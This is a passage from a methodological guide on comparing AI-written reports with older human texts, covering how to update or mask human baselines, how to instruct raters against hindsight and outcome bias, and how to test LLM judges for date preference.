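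These rules must let the author revise existing text as well as add a paragraph. Several survey authors told Fok and colleagues that one new piece of evidence can require changes to statistics, charts, text and conclusions. If the banker mentions the merger in one sentence but leaves the page on the firms' rivalry unchanged, the report will contradict itself. A judge would rightly mark it down, but the evaluator's rules would have caused the fault.

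Even a careful update may be worse than what the author would write from scratch with current facts, because it keeps the old report's plan. For a sample of tasks, the evaluator can therefore also ask the author to rewrite the report freely, in no more time than the original took. This version may favor the human, who gets a second chance at the whole task. If the model beats both versions, the choice of rules matters little. If it beats only the limited update, the evaluator should report both results.

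### Testing whether an update improved more than the facts

As with restrictions on a model, evaluators can test the updating process on tasks where nothing relevant has changed. They give the authors the same time and instructions as for other tasks, without saying which tasks are unchanged. To keep the authors from guessing, evaluators have to provide a list of possible changes for every task, including some that turn out not to matter. Judges then compare the model's output with the human text before and after the update. If the human text does better after the update, the cause must be something other than newer facts.

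Suppose that, on these unchanged tasks, the model's lead in log-odds falls from 0.40 against the original texts to 0.30 against the updated ones. The updating process itself then reduces the model's lead by about 0.10. In the earlier example, updating the banker's text reduced the lead by 0.47, so subtracting 0.10 leaves 0.37 as the effect of newer facts. The model's lead on equal information therefore rises from 0.28 to 0.38, and its win rate from 57% to 59%.

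This correction assumes that authors polish both kinds of text equally. They may make more unnecessary changes when they have to edit a section anyway. A large effect on the unchanged tasks is therefore a reason to tighten the rules and repeat the update.

### Cost and comparability

Evaluators can get recent human-written Wikipedia articles for almost nothing. Wang, Xu and colleagues spent up to about $460 per system to collect 100 AI articles, but volunteers had written the human ones for free. Replacing professional work is far more expensive. GDPval's deliverables took an average of about seven hours each, so replacing the human ones for its 220 gold tasks would take roughly 1,500 hours.

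Limited updates should take less time, but they are hard to keep up. The survey authors considered continuous updating unmanageable because they would have to keep finding and checking new papers for little academic credit. One author preferred to make changes in batches. An evaluator can do the same by updating the baseline once a year, or only when the list of relevant changes is long enough to matter.

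Changing the human texts also breaks the link with earlier scores. If an older model won 62% against the original texts and a newer one wins 60% against updated texts, the newer model may still be better, because its opponents have later facts. The evaluator should keep the original texts and, for at least one round, compare the new model with both versions. Saved outputs from the older model can also face the updated texts, but they will be at a disadvantage because their own facts are old. If the older model is still available and can search, it is better to run it again. (Forecasting contests have a similar problem, and some deal with it by testing human forecasters again each season.)

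Updating a text at least keeps the task the same, whereas a new set of Wikipedia articles also changes the subjects, which can affect scores. In Wiki Live Challenge, the agents' average writing score ranged from 17% in history to 56% in philosophy and religion, although the exact figures are uncertain because some categories contain few articles. A new set with fewer history articles could therefore raise every agent's score even if no agent had improved.

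### AI assistance in recent human texts

A language model may have written part of a human text from 2025 or 2026. Wikipedia had few rules against this when editors wrote the articles in Wiki Live Challenge. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) explains that the earlier guideline prohibited only new articles generated from scratch by a model. The stricter policy, which 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* dates to 20 March 2026, also covers text that a model adds to or rewrites in existing articles. Editors may still accept a model's suggested refinements to their own writing, so even an article that follows the new rules can contain some AI wording.

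The best figures come from Wiki Education, which trains new Wikipedia editors, most of them students. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes a check of 3,078 new articles that participants had created since 2022. The AI detector Pangram flagged 178 of them (about 6%), none from before ChatGPT's launch. More than two-thirds of the flagged articles failed verification, meaning that the cited sources did not contain the claims. A later post, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), reports that the flagged share of students' text peaked in spring 2025 and fell to just above 10% after the organisation began to intervene.

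The share is probably lower among Good Articles, which have to pass a review. But reviewers check for quality, so articles containing AI text can still pass. Outside the student programme, *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) cites estimates that AI text makes up a growing share of new Wikipedia articles.

If a model helped to write the human text, the comparison is between an AI system and a person with AI assistance. This could push the win rate in either direction, because a judge may like the smoother prose but mark down claims the sources do not support. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model's article is better than what people publish today can leave such texts in, but they do not belong in a test of unaided human skill.

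Detectors help remove AI-written texts, but they don't catch all of them. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) cites a 2025 evaluation in which Pangram made almost no errors, even on text that "humanizer" tools had reworded to avoid detection. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), however, found that after humanization, more than 96% of AI-labelled rewrites escaped both Pangram and another detector, GPTZero. The results may differ because the tests used different humanizer tools or different versions of Pangram.

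A positive result from Pangram is more informative than a negative one. When researchers tested Pangram on student edits from 2015 up to the launch of ChatGPT, it classified all of them as human. An evaluator can therefore drop flagged articles without losing much human work, although Pangram produced some false alarms on bibliographies and outlines. But Wiki Education says it has no good way to assess how much AI text Pangram misses, so an unflagged article could still contain some.

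Evidence of how someone wrote a text is more reliable than a detector score alone, and *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* recommends it instead. Evaluators who commission new work can ask for drafts and a full edit history, or have people write under supervision. Updating an older text takes less supervision if the author finished the original before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, because evaluators need to supervise only the new edits.

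## Removing dates and later information before judging

An evaluator who can't restrict the model to information from the earlier date or update the human text can still mask the two finished texts, which means removing or neutralising dates and other time-bound content before the judges read them. The evaluator can hide dates, remove later claims or make both texts contain the same facts. These edits correct for different things, so an evaluator who has only hidden the dates can't claim that both authors had the same information.

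| Edit | What goes in | What the editor changes | Bias it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide dates | Two finished texts | Publication dates, citation years and similar labels | Judges' reactions to the labels | Every later fact, and other clues to the period |
| Remove later claims | Two finished texts and the human information date | Claims the human author could not have known, and whatever rests on them | Credit for reporting later events | The influence of those events on the rest of the text, and gaps |
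| Equalise the facts | One finished text, or a shared list of facts | The wording and order, but not the facts | Any advantage from knowing more | Differences in writing |

### One paragraph edited three ways

Suppose the banker's report of June 2024 contains this paragraph, with invented firms and sources:

Redvan and Greenvan carried most of the city's parcels in 2023 (Ortiz, 2024). Each has cut its prices twice to win customers from the other. A shop that ships every day should avoid long contracts, because prices may fall again.

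The model's report of November 2026 includes this one:

> Redvan and Greenvan carried most of the city's parcels in 2023 (Ortiz, 2024). The two firms merged in March 2025 (Lind, 2025). Shops therefore have little choice of carrier, and prices will probably rise. A shop that ships every day should sign a long contract now.

The editor drops the years from the citations and replaces dates in the text with relative labels, so that 2023 becomes Year 1 and March 2025 becomes Year 3. Relative labels, unlike blanks, keep the order of events. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a test of AI trading agents, similarly replaces calendar dates with a running count of days. A judge can no longer favour the model for citing a source from 2025. But the text still mentions the merger, and anyone who remembers it knows that the author was writing after March 2025.

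To remove later claims, the editor deletes the sentence about the merger. The banker's paragraph stays the same, but the model's now goes straight from the two firms' share of the market to "Shops therefore have little choice of carrier, and prices will probably rise." The combined share of two rival firms is a poor reason to expect higher prices. A judge would mark the model down for a bad argument that the editor created.

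The editor therefore also has to delete whatever depended on the merger. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) describes a way to do this while filtering doubtful claims out of a model's answer. The method maps which claims depend on which, and keeps a claim only if it also keeps the claims that support it. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) illustrates the rule with the proof that √2 is irrational, where "*p*² is even" is valid only if the earlier step "*p*² = 2*q*²" is still there. The 2025 paper used GPT-4o to draw these maps, with no guarantee that they were correct, so a person should check them.

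This rule removes the forecast of higher prices and the advice about contracts, leaving only the model's opening sentence. That sentence is coherent, but the banker's full paragraph will easily be judged better, even though the model might have written well about the price war if it had not known how it ended. Deletion works best for facts that nothing else depends on, such as a firm's latest headcount. When the argument depends on a later fact, the evaluator should match the dates in another way or leave the task out.

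To equalise the facts, the evaluator can have the model rewrite the banker's paragraph:

> Redvan and Greenvan carried most parcels in the city in 2023 (Ortiz, 2024). Each has cut its prices twice to attract the other's customers. Since prices may drop further, daily shippers should avoid long contracts.

Both paragraphs now give the same advice for the same reason, so a judge can compare only how they express it. In a less drastic version, both authors write from the same list of facts. This also tests how they select and arrange facts, but it requires new writing by humans.

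An editor who does not know which text is the model's must edit both texts under the same written rules. If the editor changes only the model's text, placeholders and awkward joins will make it worse and show judges which text it is. The same rules can still remove more from one text than from the other, so the evaluator should report how much each text lost. In the example, deletion removes three of the model's four sentences and nothing from the banker's paragraph. If a language model smooths over the cuts in both texts, the human text will contain AI prose, and the comparison will no longer test human writing.

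### What masking hides in financial texts

Finance researchers have used masking extensively. They test whether a language model can predict share prices or credit ratings from what companies and journalists say, but when the text is old, the model's training data may include what happened next. The same problem arises when an LLM judge, a language model used in place of a human rater, assesses a report from 2024 and its training data covers 2025.

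The date alone can bring later knowledge into a judgement. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) gave models the same economic statistics under real and false dates. For the statistics available on 15 November 2008, during the financial crisis, every model made lower forecasts under the real date than under false ones.

Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, replaced each company's name and main products with "Blahblahblah" before GPT-3.5 rated news headlines. They give the example of a headline announcing that Google will report its third-quarter 2019 earnings tomorrow, which is neither good nor bad news, but which a model may rate as bad if its training data shows that the earnings were poor. To their surprise, simulated trades based on the masked headlines earned more than trades based on the originals, within the period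 covered by the model's training data. They concluded that general information about a company distorted the model's ratings more than information about later events improved them. Masking can therefore improve a judgement as well as make it fairer. Their masking was incomplete, since one masked headline about Microsoft's Xbox still named the game *Halo Infinite*.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, measured how often a model could identify the company and date from masked transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. After a small program replaced names, numbers and dates with placeholders, GPT-4o-mini still identified the company in 67% of transcripts. The researchers then had one language model mask the text and another try to identify the company and date. If the second model succeeded, the first paraphrased the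 text, and the cycle could repeat up to three times. This more thorough procedure reduced correct company identifications to 9%. GPT-4o-mini dated only 6% of the transcripts correctly after the simple masking and 3% after the thorough masking.

The thorough procedure comes from earlier work on "entity neutering". According to a seminar abstract from the Universidad de Chile, models that read more than 500,000 news articles masked in this way identified the company no more often than chance. Newer models may do so more often, at least when the masks cover only names. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), commercial models released in October 2026 identified the company behind masked news in 62% to 74% of cases, compared with a baseline of 28%. A drug approval or a store count can be enough to identify a company. Masking seems to work better on share data, which probably contains fewer distinctive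 details. When *From Knowing to Doing* hid both the stock and the date, ten attackers recovered both at most 1.5% of the time.

A text with no dates can still reveal its period. Kumar and Lease (2012), in *Dating Texts without Explicit Temporal Cues*, estimated the midpoint of people's lives from the wording of their Wikipedia biographies, with a median error of 22 years. A current model can be far more precise when the text describes conditions at the time. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) gave GPT-6 Luna undated snapshots of the economy from 147 different months, including details such as prices, policy settings and headlines. The model named the exact month in 81% of its answers and came within one month for 99% of the snapshots. A market report full of prices and company news may be nearly as easy to date.

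### What masking removes by mistake

Masking also removes context that a reader needs. Wu and colleagues give the example of a company that plans to lay off 10,000 people, which is a bad sign at a struggling retailer but may suggest careful management at a profitable technology company. A reader can't tell the two announcements apart when the company's name and the number are masked.

To measure the loss from masking, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini read 2,488 transcripts from after its knowledge cutoff and score the risk that each company's credit rating would be cut within a year. The model could not have learned the outcomes in training, so masking could not block any memory of them. With the original transcripts, a rise of one standard deviation in the model's score went with a 6.1-point rise in the probability of a downgrade. With masked transcripts, the rise in probability was 4.7 or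 4.9 points, depending on the method.

The missing words explain only part of the loss. The researchers attribute about 41% of it to the model finding different evidence or none. The other 59% arose when the model quoted the same passage as before but assessed the risk differently, so editing one sentence can change how a judge reads another.

The abstract on entity neutering is more encouraging. It reports that more than 90% of the time, a model gave the news the same rating before and after masking. But Wu and colleagues found a loss with news headlines as well as long transcripts.

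An evaluator can limit the damage by masking as little as possible. *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026), a study of stock analysts' reports, hides the company's name and the analyst's target price but keeps the other forecasts and the reasoning. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) instead replaces identifying details with similar ones from another text. The edited text reads more naturally than one with placeholders, but it is unsuitable if the judges check facts, because the swaps introduce false ones.

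### Dates as clues to authorship

Evaluators usually conceal which text came from the model, but dates in the texts can reveal it. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, showed AI models one text at a time and asked whether a human or an AI had written the prose and come up with the ideas. In 9.5% of its explanations of fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date as evidence that the text was older than language models. On AI prose with human ideas, its accuracy about the prose fell from 80.3% to 35.4% when it used this argument. A model that rewrites an old article may keep the article's dates, so they don't show who wrote the new wording.

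The dates may not have caused these errors. When the researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 texts, Opus changed four of its verdicts on the prose, the same number it changed on a second reading of the unaltered texts. Perhaps it cited dates mainly when it found little other evidence in the wording. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker model, did depend on the dates. It changed 30 of its 190 verdicts on who had the ideas, compared with 11 on a second reading of the unaltered texts, and its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 69.5%.

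Hiding dates can help to blind a weaker LLM judge but does little to blind a strong one. Across the full collection, Opus correctly classified the prose of about 99% of both the fully human and the fully AI texts. Evaluators who use a judge this strong should assume it can recognise the model's text with or without dates. The study did not test human judges, who may rely on dates more.

### Having a model rewrite the human text

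*The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, the reading-effort study from October 2026, equalised the facts by having GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite 500 news articles, ten by each of 50 authors, from a public dataset of 1990s Reuters stories. The researchers instructed the model to keep everything of substance and add no outside facts. The model refused to rewrite four articles it classed as sensitive, which left 496 pairs.

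The rewrites averaged 496 words, compared with 511 for the originals, and used longer and rarer words. A separate model, trained on records of people's eye movements, predicted that readers would need 233.4 milliseconds per word for the rewrites and 229.9 for the originals. Because the rewrites were shorter, their predicted total reading time was still lower, at 115.6 seconds compared with 117.1.

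The reading times for these pairs are predictions, and nobody measured how long people took to read them. The difference of 3.5 milliseconds per word is small compared with the predictor's average error of 15 to 16 milliseconds on test texts. Averaging over 496 pairs reduces random errors, but it would not correct a consistent error in how the predictor handles AI prose. The predictor was trained on people's reading of human prose.

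This design isolates writing, including the order in which a text presents its facts, and no longer tests research or selection. If judges preferred the rewrites, an evaluator could conclude that the model rewrites finished articles well, but not that it could have reported them.

The researchers used the rewrites exactly as the model returned them, so the pairs also match only as well as the model followed its instructions. A rewrite that corrects an old mistake or adds background brings the model's newer knowledge back into the comparison, so an evaluator should list the facts in both texts and compare the lists.

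### Checking the masks

One way to check the masking is to ask the judges to guess each text's date after they give their verdict. Asking earlier would draw their attention to dates. The exact guesses matter less than whether the judges can tell which text in a pair is newer, which they would get right half the time by chance. With 100 independent pairs, the standard error is five percentage points, so 65 correct answers would be a clear sign that the masking had failed, while 53 would not.

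A judge who can date a text doesn't necessarily use the date. GPT-6 Luna recognised the months in the consumer confidence study, but two further tests found no sign that the researchers' forecasting system built on it used that memory. The evaluator should therefore also compare verdicts on edited and unedited copies of the same texts. Some verdicts will change by chance, so Desai and colleagues' second reading of unaltered texts is a useful baseline. If 30 of 200 verdicts change when the editor hides the dates, and 28 change when judges repeat the comparison on unaltered texts, hiding the dates had little effect. With human judges, different people should judge the two versions, because someone who judged both might remember their first answer.

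If many more verdicts change, the edit may have removed an unfair advantage or damaged the text. Wu and colleagues warn that researchers can mistake lost information for successful removal of bias. To check whether hiding the dates damaged the texts, judges can compare each text with its own edited copy. If they prefer the original for 55% of the human texts and 70% of the model's, the edit has probably damaged the model's texts more.

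Deleted claims need a different test, because judges may like the text less for losing content, whether or not that content is new. The editor can make another copy of the model's text and delete older claims of similar importance, along with everything that depends on them. Suppose the model's win rate is 66% before editing, 54% without the later claims and 57% without the older ones. The log-odds of a win fall by 0.50 when the later claims are deleted and by 0.38 when the older ones are. Most of the 0.50 fall then comes from losing content of any kind, and only about 0.12 from losing newer information.

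Wu and colleagues also propose a check for individual texts, the "anonymization gap". A judge scores every text before and after masking, and the evaluator rescales each set of scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The gap is |*A*/*ρ* − *R*|, where *R* and *A* are a text's rescaled scores before and after masking and *ρ* is the correlation between the two sets. With a correlation of 0.9, a text that scores 1.0 before masking and 0.9 after it has a gap of 0, but one that falls to 0.45 has a gap of 0.5. In the study, masked scores predicted downgrades less well for transcripts with larger gaps. An evaluator can use the gap to choose which texts to reread, since a large gap may mean that the editor removed something important or that the judge had been relying on the dates.

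## Writing instructions for human raters

Masking rarely hides a text's age completely, and some evaluators leave the dates in, so raters still have to decide how much age should matter. Unless the instructions specify this, each rater will decide alone, and the win rate will combine judgments based on different criteria. For example, one rater may mark the banker's report down for omitting the merger, while another excuses the omission because the banker could not have known about it.

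Raters can also give a newer text credit for facts they cannot check. A rater who doesn't follow the delivery market may be impressed by a paragraph about a 2025 merger, whether or not the model invented the merger.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

A rater who does know about the merger may be prone to hindsight bias and outcome bias. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once you know it happened, and it could lead the rater to think the banker should have seen the merger coming. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when you have all the information the decision-maker had. The banker advised shops to avoid long contracts because prices might fall. If prices rose after the merger, the rater may think less of that advice, even while accepting that nobody could have foreseen the merger.

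The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). Students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and used it to estimate the probability of four possible outcomes. One group was not told the outcome. Four other groups each read an added sentence saying that a different one of the outcomes had happened, which was false for three of the groups. The largest effect was in one version where students gave the British a 33.8% chance of victory without the added sentence and 57.2% after reading that the British had won. Students rated the reported outcome as more likely in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

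Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. According to the passage, British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In another version of the experiment, students who believed that the British had won rated this fact's importance at 5.78 out of 7, compared with 4.28 for those who didn't know the outcome. Similarly, a rater who knows about the merger may find an old fact about one firm's debts far more important than it looked in June 2024, and blame the banker for not emphasizing it more.

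Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate the decisions in a series of medical cases from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with heart trouble. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it killed 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70, although the researchers had reminded the students to evaluate the decision itself.

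A rater might reasonably suspect that a physician whose patient died had overlooked something. The researchers therefore also used bets on a fair roulette wheel, where the decision-maker knew no more than the rater. In one bet, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, raters rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

Most raters seem to accept that outcomes should not count. After the medical experiment, seven of the eight students the researchers asked said they should ignore the outcome, but as a group those seven still showed the bias. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated successful decisions higher. An evaluator therefore can't rely on raters to report whether they followed an instruction.

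Outcome bias also affects how people judge automated systems. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) had 75 people use an automated aid in a memory test. When the aid gave wrong advice, people lost more trust in it if their own final answer was also wrong.

### Can raters disregard what they know?

Telling raters to ignore later events may not remove the influence of those events. Fischhoff gave 80 other students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. They still rated that outcome 9.2 percentage points more likely than students who had not been told it, which was not significantly less than the 10.8-point difference without the instruction. In a third experiment, students guessed how other people who did not know the outcome had answered, and the effect was 8.7 points. A rater who has to decide what the banker could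 have expected faces a similar task.

More forceful instructions did no better. Fischhoff (1976), in *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, used general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether Aladdin was Persian or Chinese. People who had not seen the answers gave the correct ones an average probability of 53%. Fischhoff then showed 109 other people the answers and asked what probabilities they would have given without seeing them. The average was 62% both with a plain instruction and when he also urged them to pay close attention, and 63% when he described the bias and advised them to think of reasons why the wrong answer might have seemed right.

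Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. A database entry on the paper, FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful replication and two failures. The successful one, with 890 participants, is the most relevant to raters because it repeated the experiment in which people had to ignore the outcome.

Reviews of the wider literature suggest that hindsight bias is real but fairly small. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. The two results are similar, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations when the groups are the same size. The 1991 review also suggests that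 general-knowledge questions can produce an unusually large effect, so the experiment with Aladdin may exaggerate the problem for raters.

Judges give a similar instruction when they tell jurors to disregard evidence they should not have heard. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants and found that the instruction did not fully remove the evidence's effect. General instructions that gave no reason for excluding the evidence were particularly inadequate.

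Surprising information seems harder to ignore. In *Jurors' Responses to Unusual Inadmissible Evidence* (2009), jurors disregarded inadmissible evidence when it was neutral but not when it was unusual. A rater may therefore find it easier to disregard a small change in prices than a merger that transformed the market.

Clear instructions are still worthwhile, because raters can't apply the same rule unless they know what it is. The evaluator should explain the reason for the rule, but shouldn't assume that raters can follow it completely.

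### Four instructions

The right instruction depends on what the win rate should measure. The table compares four options.

| Instruction | Question it fits | How raters treat later events | Most suitable texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge as a reader today | Which text serves a reader better now? | Count them if they matter to the reader | The texts a reader would choose between |
| Judge as of a stated date | Who did better work with the information available then? | Excuse their absence and give no credit for their presence | Two texts with the same information date |
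| Ignore currency | Who reasons and writes better? | Leave them out of the verdict | Two texts containing the same facts |
| Score currency separately | Which qualities go with the preference? | Count them only in the currency score | Any pair, alongside an overall verdict |

For a reader today, the instruction could say:

> Suppose you need one of these reports for a decision on 5 December 2026. Choose the one that would help you more. Count outdated or missing information against a report if it could change your decision. Do not give credit for recent dates alone. Use the attached fact sheet to check recent claims, and tell us about any important claim you cannot check.

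This wording gives the model credit for mentioning the merger, which is right if the aim is to choose a report to publish now. Raters are asked to check claims so that an invented merger doesn't earn the same credit as a real one.

The same wording also suits all four cells of the two-by-two comparison.

For judging as of an earlier date, it could say:

> Judge both reports as if today were 30 June 2024. The attached packet shows what people could have known by then. Do not mark a report down for leaving out later events, or for a reasonable forecast that turned out to be wrong. Give no credit for information about later events. Mark a report down if it misses something important that was public by 30 June. We are comparing the authors' skill, and one author could not have known what happened next.

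If the task asked for a report as of June 2024, raters should treat any mention of a later event as an error, and the evaluator should change the fourth sentence to say so.

This instruction works best when neither text contains later information, as when a date-limited model's report is compared with the banker's original. Raters then need to ignore only what they themselves know about later events. If the model's report describes the merger and bases all its advice on it, raters have no good way to follow the instruction, because they would have to imagine the report the model would have written without knowing about the merger.

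For ignoring currency, it could say:

> Choose the report with the better reasoning and writing, regardless of how recent its information is. If a statement is out of date, assume it was correct when it was written. Do not reward or penalise a report for covering or omitting recent events.

Raters don't need to know the date of either text to follow this rule, so it is compatible with masking. But they may excuse real mistakes. If the banker gave the wrong market share for 2023, a rater who assumes the figure has since changed will overlook the error. Someone else should check accuracy, or both texts should contain the same facts, as when a model rewrites a human article.

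For separate scores, it could say:

> Score each report from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) on five questions. Writing: is it clear and well organised? Reasoning: do its conclusions follow from its facts? Accuracy: were its statements true when the author wrote them? Coverage: does it include the important facts that were public by 30 June 2024? Currency: is what it says still true and complete on 5 December 2026? Do not lower the other four scores because a report is out of date.

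Raters should also give an overall verdict under one of the other instructions, because the scores don't show how much each quality matters. Suppose the model wins 68% of overall verdicts, and its average currency score is well above the human's while its reasoning score is about the same. This suggests that newer information accounts for much of the lead, but it doesn't measure how much. A rater who likes the up-to-date report may also raise its reasoning score, or may prefer it for a quality that isn't on the list.

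To help identify what raters are responding to, researchers can compare currency scores for tasks where relevant facts have changed with scores for tasks where none have. If the model also gets higher currency scores for a guide to long division, raters are probably responding to recent dates or a modern style rather than to newer facts.

Averaging the scores into one number would again mix newer knowledge with better quality. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a research tool in which a language model scores each web page from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, authority and timeliness. In one example, a search for sources on leisure activities for business travellers found an announcement of a 2025 travel photography competition. The page scored 1 for helpfulness and 2 for authority, but its 5 for timeliness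 raised its average to 2.67.

### Whether to show raters the dates

Raters can't judge whether a text is timely if they don't know how old it is. Huang and colleagues asked 11 doctoral students in computer science to rate 30 of the tool's sources and 30 of its finished reports, and compared their ratings with those of an LLM judge. The largest gap was in the timeliness of sources, which the students rated 3.40 on average and the LLM 4.15. The researchers attribute this mainly to sources that did not clearly show a publication date, and suggest that the LLM could infer a date from its training and clues in the text.

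The missing dates probably explain only part of the gap in timeliness ratings. The LLM gave higher average ratings than the students on all eight measures in the study. For sources, its average was 0.75 points higher on timeliness, compared with 0.58 on helpfulness and 0.61 on authority, so most of the timeliness gap could come from its general tendency to give higher ratings. The study also can't show whose ratings of the undated sources were right, because it compares the two sets of ratings only with each other.

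Showing raters a date may introduce its own bias. In a randomised trial reported in *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020), 133 novice reviewers each assessed one of 19 machine learning papers. Reviewers who saw a note that a similar conference had already rejected their paper scored it 0.78 points lower on a 10-point scale than those who did not see the note (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). A rejection is a more obvious sign of poor quality than an old date, so the effect of a date may be smaller. A date could also help the older text, for example if a rater takes a date before ChatGPT's release as a sign of human work.

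To apply the as-of rule, the evaluator can give raters one date for both texts and hide each text's publication date. Raters then know which events to disregard without learning from the date which text is newer. This works well when the texts' information dates match, although other clues may still reveal which is newer.

When raters give separate scores, it can help to have them score writing and reasoning first, with the dates hidden, and then show them the dates before they score accuracy, coverage and currency. They should not be able to change their first scores. Stelmakh and colleagues suggest a similar order for conferences, which could hide a paper's past rejections until reviewers have formed their own opinion.

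A reader today would normally see the publication date, so evaluators who use that instruction can show the date where and how it appears on the published page. If they are unsure how much the date affects the verdicts, they can show it to a random half of the raters.

### Expert raters and what to give them

Raters need to know the subject to tell an avoidable omission from an unavoidable one. A specialist in delivery firms may remember that a third rival was already important in June 2024 and rightly blame the banker for leaving it out. But the same specialist has probably followed the merger closely, and so has more later knowledge to disregard. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that familiarity with a task can affect the size of hindsight bias, but this doesn't mean that experts are immune.

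Professionals use outcomes when they judge their colleagues. Baron and Hershey describe a 1981 study by Mitchell and Kalb in which nurses read about mistakes such as leaving a bed rail down. The nurses held a colleague more responsible if the patient fell out of bed than if nothing happened. This does not clearly prove bias, because a fall may suggest that the patient was already restless and the colleague should have noticed.

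An omission in an old report can be a similar clue. If the banker doesn't mention a merger that happened nine months later, a rater may wonder whether the banker missed rumours about it. The rater can check this against a packet of what was known at the time. For the delivery report, the packet could contain the original request, the June 2024 cutoff, a short list of the main firms and prices, and a few articles from that spring. If there were rumours of a merger, the packet should include them and any reasons people gave for doubting them.

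The choice of articles can introduce hindsight. Someone who knows about the merger may select every early article about the smaller firm's debts, which makes the merger look inevitable. It is safer to choose sources by a fixed rule, such as the most prominent trade articles from the three months before the cutoff, and to have someone who has not read either report collect them.

The packet should also help raters imagine other outcomes. According to *Metacognitive Experiences and Human Judgment*, the size of hindsight bias depends on how easily the known outcome and its alternatives come to mind. For example, an article from May 2024 that predicts another year of price cuts would remind raters that the merger was only one possibility. Fischhoff suggested asking yourself whether you would have believed the opposite if told it was true, but he had no evidence that this works.

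A packet can't remove bias completely. The raters in the roulette experiment had all the relevant information and still let the result affect their judgement. For a less familiar subject, the evaluator may find raters who have not heard about the later events. These raters can learn the background from the packet, and if neither text mentions anything later, they have no later knowledge to ignore. After the verdict, the evaluator can ask which later events each rater already knew about.

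Raters who judge as readers today need a different fact sheet, with current facts and sources, that covers the relevant changes since the human text was written. Someone should check any other recent claims in the model's report before judging begins. Otherwise raters may reject a true claim because it isn't on the sheet.

### Pilot items

The best way to find out whether raters follow an instruction is to give them some comparisons in which the correct verdict is known. The evaluator can make two copies of the banker's report that differ in only one respect. (Date controls, which keep the text the same and change the date at which raters judge it, are another option.)

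| Difference between the copies | Correct verdict as a reader today | Correct verdict as of June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| One adds the merger of March 2025 | The copy with the merger | Tie |
| One omits a major rival from 2024 | The complete copy | The complete copy |
| One gives a wrong market share for 2023 | The accurate copy | The accurate copy |

The merger item tests whether raters can disregard later events. The other two items test whether raters go too far and excuse every fault in an old text. The verdicts in the last column assume the task did not set a date. If the task asked for a report as of June 2024, the copy with the merger should lose.

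Raters who see two nearly identical copies side by side will quickly notice the difference and may guess the purpose of the test. The purpose is harder to guess if different raters compare each copy with the same model report. Under the as-of rule, adding the merger to the banker's report should not change the model's win rate. Suppose the model wins 60% of 100 comparisons with the original and 45% of 100 with the copy that mentions the merger. The gap is about twice its standard error, so raters are probably still giving credit for later news.

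Using different raters matters because many students in Baron and Hershey's first experiment said they repeated their earlier rating when they recognised a case. Repeated ratings would make the bias look smaller than it is.

If raters fail a pilot item, the evaluator should ask them why. Some may have misunderstood the rule, which clearer wording can fix. Others may have understood it but still preferred the text that mentions the merger. More explanation may not help them, so it is better to match the information in the two texts. The evaluator should repeat the pilot with the same wording in later rounds, because raters can become stricter over time.

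## Testing LLM judges for date preference and outdated knowledge

An LLM judge costs much less than a panel of professionals and can use the same instructions and pilot items. But two faults may distort its comparisons between texts of different ages. It may prefer the text with the more recent date, even if the date has no bearing on quality. Its knowledge may also be out of date. If its training data ended in 2024, it may assume the March 2025 merger of the two delivery firms was made up and mark the model's report down.

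A judge's preference for recent dates favours the model's report, while its outdated knowledge favours the banker's, so the two faults can offset each other. Suppose the preference adds 10 percentage points to the model's win rate on every task, and outdated knowledge subtracts 20 points on the half of the tasks where relevant facts have changed. The model's win rate is then 10 points too low on those tasks and 10 points too high on the rest. These errors cancel out in the overall win rate, so the evaluator needs a separate test for each fault.

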